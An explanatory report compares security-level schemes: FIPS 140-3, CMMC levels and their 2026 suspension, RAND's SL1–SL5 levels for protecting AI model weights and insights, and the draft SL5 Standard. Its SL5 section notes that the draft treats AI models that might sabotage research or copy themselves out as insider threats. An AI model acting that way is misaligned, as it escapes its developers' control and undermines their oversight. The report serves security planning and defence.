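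ISO/IEC published a new edition of 19790 in February 2025. It keeps the four levels and eleven areas, adds some requirements and removes others, and has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. atsec's *Exciting News* reports that the companion test standard also has a 2025 edition, and that the revision drew on five years of comments from laboratories, manufacturers and the validation programme's staff. INCITS (2025), an American standards body, issued an identical version in October 2025.

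NIST does not appear to have adopted the 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC text for FIPS 140-3. Its standards page, updated in November 2025, still lists the 2012 text with its 2015 corrections. *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, NIST's log of changes to the programme's guidance, lists no switch to the 2025 edition in its 2026 entries. An American edition of the ISO/IEC text does not change the federal standard. For now, then, "Level 3" in a FIPS 140-3 certificate refers to the 2012 requirements as NIST has modified them, and a supplier who claims Level 3 under the 2025 edition is claiming something slightly different.

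Requirements can also change between editions of NIST's guidance. The April 2026 update covers physical noise sources, the components that supply a module with randomness. Until the end of 2026, NIST strongly recommends evaluating them under several operating conditions, and after that it will require this evaluation. A module validated in 2025 and one validated in 2027 may both be Level 3, although the later one must pass a check that was optional for the earlier one.

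## CMMC levels: how sensitive the information held is

A contractor's CMMC level depends first on the information that the US government shares with it or pays it to produce, not on the contractor's own security. In the preamble to its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense wrote that the standards rise from level to level, "depending on the type and sensitivity of the information" that a company holds. The department then sets requirements and a type of assessment for each level.

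### The two kinds of protected information

Federal Contract Information (FCI) is information not intended for public release that the government provides to a contractor, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. The definition in the Department of War's *About CMMC* (the Department of Defense now uses that name) excludes simple transactional information, such as the details needed to process a payment. An unpublished timetable for delivering army blankets would be FCI.

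Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect with special handling rules. The government, or a contractor on its behalf, may hold it. An engineering drawing of a missile part could be CUI. Before a 2010 executive order set up a single CUI programme, agencies used more than 100 markings for this sort of information.

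CMMC covers only a narrow range of sensitivity, because public information needs no level and classified information falls under separate rules. Within that range, sensitivity depends on the information's legal status, not on how much harm its theft would do. A drawing is CUI if a rule covers it, whether its theft would set a weapons programme back a year or do no harm.

### Requirements, assessors and pass marks

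The table below follows the rule in the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) as it stood in June 2026. The department suspended part of the rule a month later.

| Status | Information | Requirements | Assessor | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15, from the federal acquisition rules | The contractor, every year | All 15 |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor, every three years | 110 points, or 88 for a conditional pass |
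| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI, where the contract calls for an outside check | The same 110 | An independent firm, every three years | 110 points, or 88 for a conditional pass |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI, generally on the department's most critical programmes and technologies | The 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | A government assessment centre, every three years, after a C3PAO has certified Level 2 | All 24, or 20 for a conditional pass |

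Level 1 consists of basic precautions, such as escorting visitors and controlling who has access to the system. Level 2 adds multi-factor authentication, FIPS-validated encryption and a written security plan, among many other requirements. At Level 3 a contractor also needs a security operations centre that operates around the clock, an incident team that it can deploy within 24 hours, and penetration tests at least once a year.

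The Level 2 score weights requirements rather than counting how many are met. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it misses. It loses five for those whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI. The lowest possible score, with every deduction taken, is −203.

A contractor with at least 88 points can pass conditionally and then has 180 days to meet the requirements it missed. With one exception, each of those requirements must be worth only one point. A firm that misses 22 one-point requirements can therefore pass conditionally with 88 points, while a firm that misses a single five-point requirement fails despite its higher score of 105.

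The exception is encryption. A contractor loses five points if it does not encrypt CUI at all, but only three if its encryption lacks FIPS validation, and in the latter case it may still pass conditionally. The rule for federal agencies' own data is stricter and treats unvalidated encryption as no encryption.

An assessor can also mark a requirement as met when the contractor does not fully comply with it. This happens if the contractor has documented a lasting exception, such as test equipment that cannot comply, or has a plan to correct a temporary deficiency. The rule's example of a temporary deficiency is a FIPS-validated product that needs a patch when the patched version has not yet been validated.

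### Who picks the level

A programme manager, or the office that needs the purchase, picks the level for each contract. The starting point is whether the contractor will handle FCI or CUI. The rule also lists factors to weigh:

- how critical the related military capability is
- the type of acquisition programme or technology
- the threat of losing the FCI or CUI that the work involves
- the impact if someone exploits a security weakness
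- other relevant policies, including guidance from the official who approves the programme's milestones

Most of these factors concern the consequences of losing the information, but the threat of loss also depends on who wants it and how hard they are likely to try. None of the factors concerns how good the contractor's security is. Two programme managers could weigh them differently and set different levels for very similar drawings.

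The rules for subcontractors show more clearly that the level doesn't depend only on how sensitive the information is. If a prime contractor needs Level 3 and passes CUI to a subcontractor, the subcontractor needs at least Level 2 (C3PAO). A drawing that the prime contractor must protect at Level 3 can therefore go to a workshop that meets 24 fewer requirements, even though the drawing is just as sensitive there.

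### Where the levels measure something else

The two forms of Level 2 have the same requirements but provide different levels of assurance. After a self-assessment, the contractor reports a score, such as 105 out of 110, to a government database. After a third-party assessment, the C3PAO files a result for every objective under every requirement, along with digital fingerprints that show whether the contractor later altered the evidence files. In both cases, one of the contractor's senior officials must affirm every year that the company still complies.

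Level 3 also concerns a type of attacker, the advanced persistent threat. The rule defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, who pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders' efforts. One of the 24 extra requirements is to train staff about these attackers. Others, such as searching the network for intruders who have got past the existing controls, make more sense against them than against opportunistic criminals.

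Even so, a Level 3 status does not mean that a contractor can keep such an attacker out. The department says it requires the level because a programme is critical, and the assessors check whether the 24 measures are in place. The penetration-testing requirement does not specify how strong an attacker the testers must imitate, whereas the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis does.

The scope of the assessment also widens with the level. Suppose a factory has a computer-controlled lathe that stores drawings containing CUI and is too old to secure fully. At Level 2, the contractor lists the lathe in its security plan, and the assessor reads the plan but does not assess the lathe. At Level 3, government assessors check the lathe against all 24 extra requirements and may check some of the Level 2 requirements, though the contractor can meet a requirement by putting another device in front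 of the lathe. Moving from Level 2 (C3PAO) to Level 3 therefore changes the requirements, the assessor and the set of machines examined.

### Two firms with the same network

A blanket maker and a firm that machines missile parts could run identical networks in the same way, both meeting all 110 requirements, and still hold different CMMC levels. The blanket maker would assess itself at Level 1 because it holds only a delivery timetable, while the parts maker would have Level 2 (Self) because it holds CUI drawings.

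The parts maker is not more secure than the blanket maker, though its higher level gives that impression. Level 1 means that the blanket maker claims to meet 15 requirements, which correspond to 17 of the 110 at Level 2. The firm may or may not meet the other 93. The parts maker's level gives a reader more information because it covers all 110, but a buyer would be mistaken to treat this difference in what the firms have claimed as a difference between their networks.

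Suppose the blanket maker then wins a contract for body armour and receives a CUI drawing. It needs Level 2 from that day, although its network has not changed. A level is therefore best read as a minimum, because a firm that holds it has claimed, or shown an assessor, that it meets at least that level's requirements. The level is a less reliable guide to what information the firm holds, because a contractor can seek certification before it has a contract that requires it.

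The two firms do differ in risk, because a stolen blanket timetable would do the army little harm and a foreign intelligence service is more likely to go after missile drawings. The same network may therefore be adequate for one firm but not the other. The parts maker's Level 2 status does not show whether its 110 measures are enough to protect its drawings from the people who want them.

If a company trains an AI model with its own money for commercial sale, the model's weights would normally be neither FCI nor CUI, because the company does not create them for the government or under a government contract. They would therefore not trigger any CMMC level, however much damage their theft might do. Proposals to extend defence security rules to AI could change this.

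### Impact categories

US federal agencies rate their own systems as Low, Moderate or High impact depending on whether a security failure would have a limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic effect. They consider confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. A system that publishes storm warnings holds nothing secret, but it could still rate High because people may die if it fails. CMMC has no equivalent rating, because a contractor needs a level only if it handles FCI or CUI.

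Both scales apply when a contractor stores CUI with a cloud provider. The provider must meet the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, or an equivalent. This minimum is the same at Levels 2 and 3, so a higher CMMC level does not imply a higher impact category. A contractor on one of the department's most critical programmes may use a Moderate cloud service, although Level 3's 24 extra requirements still apply to the CUI stored there.

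### The suspension of July 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside certification a normal condition for contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July. The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* describes the two memoranda behind the decision. Contracting officers must remove Level 2 (C3PAO) and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and existing contracts. Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 remains, as do the contract clauses requiring firms to protect the information. The government will also assess some contractors itself.

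The reasons were the cost and supply of assessments and the burden on small firms. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and severe shortages of third-party assessors, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. In 2024 the department had estimated that 8,350 medium and large organisations would need a C3PAO assessment, and it expected 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth.

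For ordinary CUI contracts, the suspension was close to a controlled experiment on the levels because it changed only the depth of checking. The drawings were as sensitive on 14 July as on 12 July, and the same 110 requirements applied. The department could make this change because sensitivity determines which requirements apply, but the department chooses the type of assessor separately. That choice also depends on cost and on how many assessors there are.

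Dropping Level 3 removed its 24 extra requirements as well as its assessors. A contract for one of the most critical programmes and one for a routine spare part can now both carry Level 2 (Self), provided both involve CUI. Programme managers may still ask for additional protections where law and regulation allow, but the level no longer shows which contract is for the critical programme.

Prime contractors can still demand outside checks. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm whose staff include CMMC assessors. Of the respondents, 78.2% were continuing towards certification or already had it from a third party. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements, although most had heard nothing from them about the pause. Redspin has a commercial interest in the results,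 and firms that reply to an assessor's survey are probably keener on assessment than others. Still, some buyers evidently want a deeper check than the government now requires for the same information.

### What the reform task force has proposed

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and asked industry for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which favoured the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said the framework should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism applies equally to self-assessments and C3PAO certificates, since a contractor at Level 2 needs either only once every three years.

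Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the task force had concluded clearer marking of CUI has the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies that bear the costs of CMMC. SmartCert had a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems that would keep it from passing.

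MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that other witnesses at the hearing said poor marking raises costs, because when agencies mark data inconsistently, a company may secure a whole package although only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, added that firms often cannot solve this by removing the sensitive details, because a drawing without them is useless to the subcontractor that has to heat-treat the part.

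Better marking would change which firms need Level 2 but not how they are checked, whereas the suspension changed only the checking. The department can therefore adjust sensitivity and checking independently. A reformed programme could, for example, send outside assessors only to the firms whose information matters most.

The testimony about marking is also a reason to doubt that the levels measure sensitivity well. A contractor's level depends on how its information is labeled, so if agencies mark too much as CUI, some contractors at Level 2 hold little that an adversary would want.

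### How accurate are self-assessments?

With outside certification suspended, contractors now produce most Level 2 results themselves. The most direct test of these results would be to compare a firm's own score with the score government assessors gave the same network. By October 2024 the government's assessment centre had assessed 357 organisations, including the major prime contractors. It gives priority to critical programmes, known threats and requests from the department's leaders, so even a full comparison for these 357 would not show how a typical small supplier scores itself. If a later government assessment contradicts a contractor's CMMC status, the government's result replaces it.

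Two news reports from August 2026 give reason to doubt contractors' self-assessment scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covered surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, two companies that sell security products or services to contractors. The articles appeared a day apart and may draw partly on the same data. Doubts among the people who produced the scores are worth taking seriously, but they do not show how large the errors are or how many firms made them.

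On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that the companies had claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they did not meet the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts, and that they had submitted inaccurate assessments. For much of that time they allegedly had no proper system security plans. Under CMMC's scoring rules, an assessor cannot complete an assessment without an up-to-date plan, so an outside assessor would probably have noticed such a gap early.

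The government did not identify a data breach in its allegations, and the case settled without a court finding that the allegations were true. Still, the case suggests that an inaccurate self-assessment can go uncorrected for years. It does not show how often other contractors' self-assessments are wrong, because prosecutors pursue firms they already suspect.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessing firms, defended CMMC in its response to the task force. It called the programme's private, market-based approach the opposite of bureaucracy, but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, and its case would be much stronger with published scores from both the contractor and an independent assessor for each firm in a random sample.

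## RAND's SL1 to SL5: which attackers a system can likely thwart

RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can likely thwart, whereas CMMC levels start from the information a contractor holds. RAND wrote the levels to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and considered only theft, copying and mimicry of those weights. The levels don't cover sabotaging a model or misusing it through its ordinary public interface.

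### The five operational capacities

RAND sorts attacking operations by resources and capability into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The table follows the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report. Each row describes a reference operation, and an attack belongs in the lowest category whose reference operation it does not clearly exceed.

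| Category | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
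| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

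The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so the steps are as uneven as those in CMMC.

The categories classify operations rather than organisations, so the same attacker can fall into more than one. A skilled criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it sends the same malicious e-mail to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation if it then spends three months on one of them. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to judge both what a state can do and how badly it wants the developer's weights.

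RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification, because attackers vary separately in money, skill, staff and access. By definition, each category of attacker has all the capacities of the categories below it. A company whose likely attacker fits no category is supposed to pick the closest one and adjust its defences.

### Five levels, each defined by an outcome

The five security levels correspond to the five operational capacities:

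- SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, where the attacks are untargeted or take moderate effort (OC2).
- SL3: it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5: one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

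RAND makes its most cautious claim about SL5, the level with the strongest attackers. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

RAND does not put a number on "likely", but the number matters a great deal when a system faces repeated attacks over several years. Suppose a system would defeat 95% of the OC4 operations aimed at it. If there are twenty operations and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That chance would be higher if attackers learned from earlier failures and lower if they kept repeating one method. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so the developer should care more about this overall chance than about the 5% chance that any single operation succeeds.

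### From attack vectors to a list of measures

For each level, RAND also wrote a benchmark listing the measures it estimates are the minimum for a system to meet the level's goal. It began by interviewing experts, 32 according to the report's description of its method and 31 according to its conclusion. Of the 32, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government security specialists. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

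RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, from the interviews and published sources and grouped them into nine categories. They range from exploiting software that hasn't been updated to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Most have documented real-world uses. RAND also included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several vouched that it had been used in attacks that never became public.

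The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each operational capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is their estimate of the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only the widely available protections of the SL1 benchmark. For vectors aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The attacker also had to be willing to try it, given the cost and risk.

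Each score represents the attacker in the category who is best at that technique. OC3's score for one technique may be based on an employee and its score for another on a criminal gang, so there may be no real attacker who matches OC3's scores on every technique.

A countermeasure against an attack vector enters the benchmarks at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. If a vector scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 2 for OC3, its countermeasure enters at SL3. The rule is somewhat conservative, since 2 is still a low score on a scale that runs to 5.

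For example, countermeasures to social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) get stronger as the attackers improve. Experts in the 2026 work on algorithmic insights, which used the same categories of attacker, rated social engineering feasible even for OC1, so countermeasures belong at the first level. The SL1 benchmark includes multi-factor authentication and basic security training for new employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the authentication requirement in their own first level. SL2 adds e-mail security tools and hardware security keys for sensitive actions. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, so a thief who fools an employee still doesn't get the file.

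Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. Many companies may never have considered these eight, because only companies facing state attackers need to defend against them.

Readers cannot infer a measure's feasibility score from its level, because RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with experts. The adjustments account for how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs in case one defence fails. The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and these numbers cannot be derived from the feasibility scores.

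The benchmarks therefore rest on informed opinion at every step. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores are not strict averages, and RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass". Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, so a few people may have determined some of the 190 scores. The method also does not include building a system to a benchmark and attacking it.

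### What the benchmarks contain

The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The table gives examples of what each level adds and the outside standards it draws on.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Outside standards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, internal security reviews | "Traditional" stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model |
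| SL2 | Weights only on servers, logged visitors, mandatory external reviews | "Initial" stage of the same model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, an elite outside team that tries to break in | "Advanced" stage; NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; in future, the measures in CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, employee integrity tests | "Optimal" stage; SLSA Level 3; FedRAMP High |
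| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |

The Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes networks that do not trust a device merely because it is inside them. SLSA grades how well a software producer protects its code on the way to the user. Sensitive Compartmented Information is a category of classified intelligence material.

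RAND borrows measures from CMMC and FedRAMP, which do not rank attackers, because it judges that the measures also help prevent theft by a given class of attacker. A developer following the SL3 benchmark needs the measures in CMMC Level 3 but does not need CMMC status. The Department of Defense's July 2026 suspension therefore does not change this part of the benchmark.

The benchmarks also mix assurance with security functionality, so a higher SL benchmark requires better evidence about the protections as well as more protections. Internal reviews suffice at SL1, while SL3 calls for an outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code.

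A company cannot offset a gap in one area by spending more in another. RAND's example is a system with comprehensive security except for one extra, poorly protected copy of the weights. RAND has no lowest-rating rule like the one in FIPS 140-3, but it gives similar advice, generally recommending that companies complete one level before investing in the next.

### Why insiders and criminal syndicates share a level

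RAND's OC3 category includes both a disgruntled researcher, who has a badge and a login, and a ten-person gang, which has tools and experience but no inside access. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The necessary measures overlap only in part, so the SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both.

Defenses against outside hackers and insiders overlap, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop looks much like that employee to the rest of the network. Reducing the number of people who can reach the model weights, and making the interfaces to them resistant to copying, helps against both.

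Grouping by cost helps a company plan a budget, but it is less useful to someone outside the company because one number covers both external attacks and insider theft. Suppose a developer keeps professional gangs out but lets 300 employees copy the weights at will. It is not at SL3, because one disgruntled employee could take the weights, yet "SL2" understates its defences against criminals. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

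### When the measures and the outcome disagree

A system can meet the benchmark for a security level without meeting the level's definition, or the reverse. Suppose a company has every measure in the SL3 benchmark, and ten criminals steal its weights after four months' work. One theft does not prove that the company fell short of the SL3 definition, since "likely" allows for some failures. How the criminals got in is better evidence of whether it did.

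The gang may have found a forgotten backup. In that case the company's policy on copies, which the benchmark includes from SL2, did not work, and a careful assessor could have caught the failure. If the gang instead used a technique that nobody had considered in 2024, the benchmark was incomplete, and an assessor would have passed a system that never met the definition of SL3. RAND expects such cases, since its scores estimate feasibility at the time of writing and it assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts.

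The attackers may also have changed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to make less-resourced adversaries increasingly capable. If AI tools let ten criminals do what used to take a hundred specialists, their staff and budget still match OC3 but their capability matches OC4. Since the definitions compare operations by capability, OC4 is the better classification, and the company's SL3 system did not fail against an OC3 attacker. But the company now needs SL4 to keep criminals out, so the category names can become outdated even if the scale does not.

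The SL3 benchmark includes 802.1X, a protocol that checks devices before they join a network. Suppose a company doesn't use it but keeps its weights on isolated machines, which the benchmarks do not require until SL4. If a gang breaks into the office network and never reaches the weights, the company may well meet the definition of SL3, even though it fails a strict reading of the benchmark.

RAND would probably side with the definition here. It distinguishes organisations that consistently fall short of a benchmark from those that achieve similar goals in a slightly different way, and it wants the lists to inform security teams' decisions rather than replace them. That is sensible advice for a security team, but an assessor deciding between pass and fail would need rules on which substitutes count. RAND provides none, because it describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor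 a compliance regime".

Evidence that a system has resisted attacks is also hard to get. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A company with no known thefts may have excellent security, no serious attackers, or an undetected theft.

Deliberately attacking a system gives more direct evidence of its security. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises on strategically important AI systems, led by the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would use unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and social engineering, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. Unlike a checklist, these exercises can test whether the defences work together.

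A full imitation takes much more time and money at higher levels. An exercise that matched the OC3 reference operation would take months and up to $1 million, and one that matched OC5 would take years and up to $1 billion. Assessors can save time by giving the testers a head start, such as the source code or a login, but they then have to judge how much that head start would help a real attacker.

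Each failed break-in also adds only a little evidence that a system is secure. If attackers fail in ten out of ten independent exercises, their true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A successful break-in is more informative because it identifies a gap the company can close.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, in which case the additional measures at SL4 and SL5 would add no protection. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve.

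Public evidence does little to show whether a level's security measures would stop the attackers it is meant for. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected attacks will underestimate the strongest attackers. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the experts' claims. The evidence linking measures to outcomes is therefore weakest at the levels meant to stop the most dangerous thieves.

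One heated argument was over whether to limit how fast data can leave a system that has access to the weights. The case for limits is partly that they slow theft. A one-terabyte file takes less than 12 days to leave at one megabyte per second, but more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. Supporters thought a limit could stop theft without much harm to legitimate use, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and severely disruptive. A limit on one channel doesn't prevent theft by other routes, such as carrying the weights out on a disk.

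The experts also disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. More restrictive interfaces would ease the disagreement, since researchers who can run experiments on the weights but cannot copy them pose less risk.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run security infrastructure and of confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a program is working on it. In 2024 they thought confidential computing was feasible for model weights in the near term but not yet ready for production.

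RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against high-priority operations by highly capable states.

### Levels for algorithmic insights

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They kept the five operational capacities and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The older levels for weights became WSL1 to WSL5, so "SL4" alone no longer shows what a system protects. A company could aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target its weights.

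Insights are harder to contain than weights because they may exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, while a weight file can stay on a few servers. Workshop participants noted that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data are very useful for protecting a terabyte of weights, but they can't stop the leak of an idea that fits in a sentence.

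Protecting insights from the same class of attacker therefore requires different measures, mainly compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, this means informally sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, ISL4 separates them cryptographically, and ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The weights still need an appropriate security level of their own, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the insights behind them.

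The method resembled the one from 2024 but was more formal in places. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts, half of them attending remotely, judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, then compared attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences to find levels that were too strict or too lax. The final list has 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as eliciting secrets in conversation.

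The comparison is still between expert opinions, which varied with the experts' backgrounds. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A panel with a different mix of experts might have defined ISL4 differently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes what an organisation would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, but does not settle which insights deserve protection. In 2024 RAND had placed its benchmarks closer to prescriptive schemes such as FIPS 140-3 and IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, though it did not intend them to be fully prescriptive. Neither report obliges anyone to meet a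 level, so a regulator who made one compulsory would have to justify that separately.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to turn SL5, the top level, into requirements. It published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 as version 0.1. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

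The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. It reprints controls from the catalogue and adds what SL5 requires. For example, the NIST control on access control vestibules, which are double-doored entrances, lets the organisation choose where to install them. The overlay requires them at every entry and exit point of a "Red Zone", an area where people or machines may handle protected information, so an inspector can check compliance by walking round the building.

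The proposed network has no outside connections. Inside it, the weights that need SL5 protection stay in "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and cryptographically signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if other defences fail, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. That validation would not rule out a hidden flaw such as ROCA. Using two suppliers guards against such a flaw because unrelated products are less likely to share it.

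"SL5" also covers more in the draft than in RAND's report. The draft aims to protect the integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets as well as their confidentiality, and those assets include AI research, inputs and outputs. It treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, although this version has no measures specific to them. A developer could therefore meet RAND's definition for weights without meeting the Task Force's.

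A developer that meets every requirement in version 0.1 would not necessarily be at SL5 either. Thiergart and colleagues state that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and they leave the full mapping to later versions. Where the draft gives no value for a control's setting, each organisation chooses its own, so two compliant developers could have different protections. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities, so facility accreditation is a self-assessment.

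Three of the open questions could change the design. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data, since current methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If they cannot, training one model across distant sites may be impractical, because the sites would have to exchange large volumes of data on physical disks.

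## Other ways of ranking attackers

RAND's operational capacities describe whole operations, including their staff, budget, time and starting access. Two older methods rank attackers differently. Common Criteria evaluators score the effort a particular attack takes, while the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants, describe an adversary in words.

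### Attack potential: a score for one attack

As the EAL rises, evaluators must check that a product resists a higher attack potential. They calculate attack potential with a points table in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook that accompanies the Common Criteria.

| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop an attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
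| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the product, or number of samples | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) |
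| Equipment | Tools and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Restricted information is what a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical information is what only a few individuals know. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day with the target and fewer than ten samples. It is "none" if the attack takes longer than the target stays useful, as when a thief needs two weeks to extract a key that the owner changes every week.

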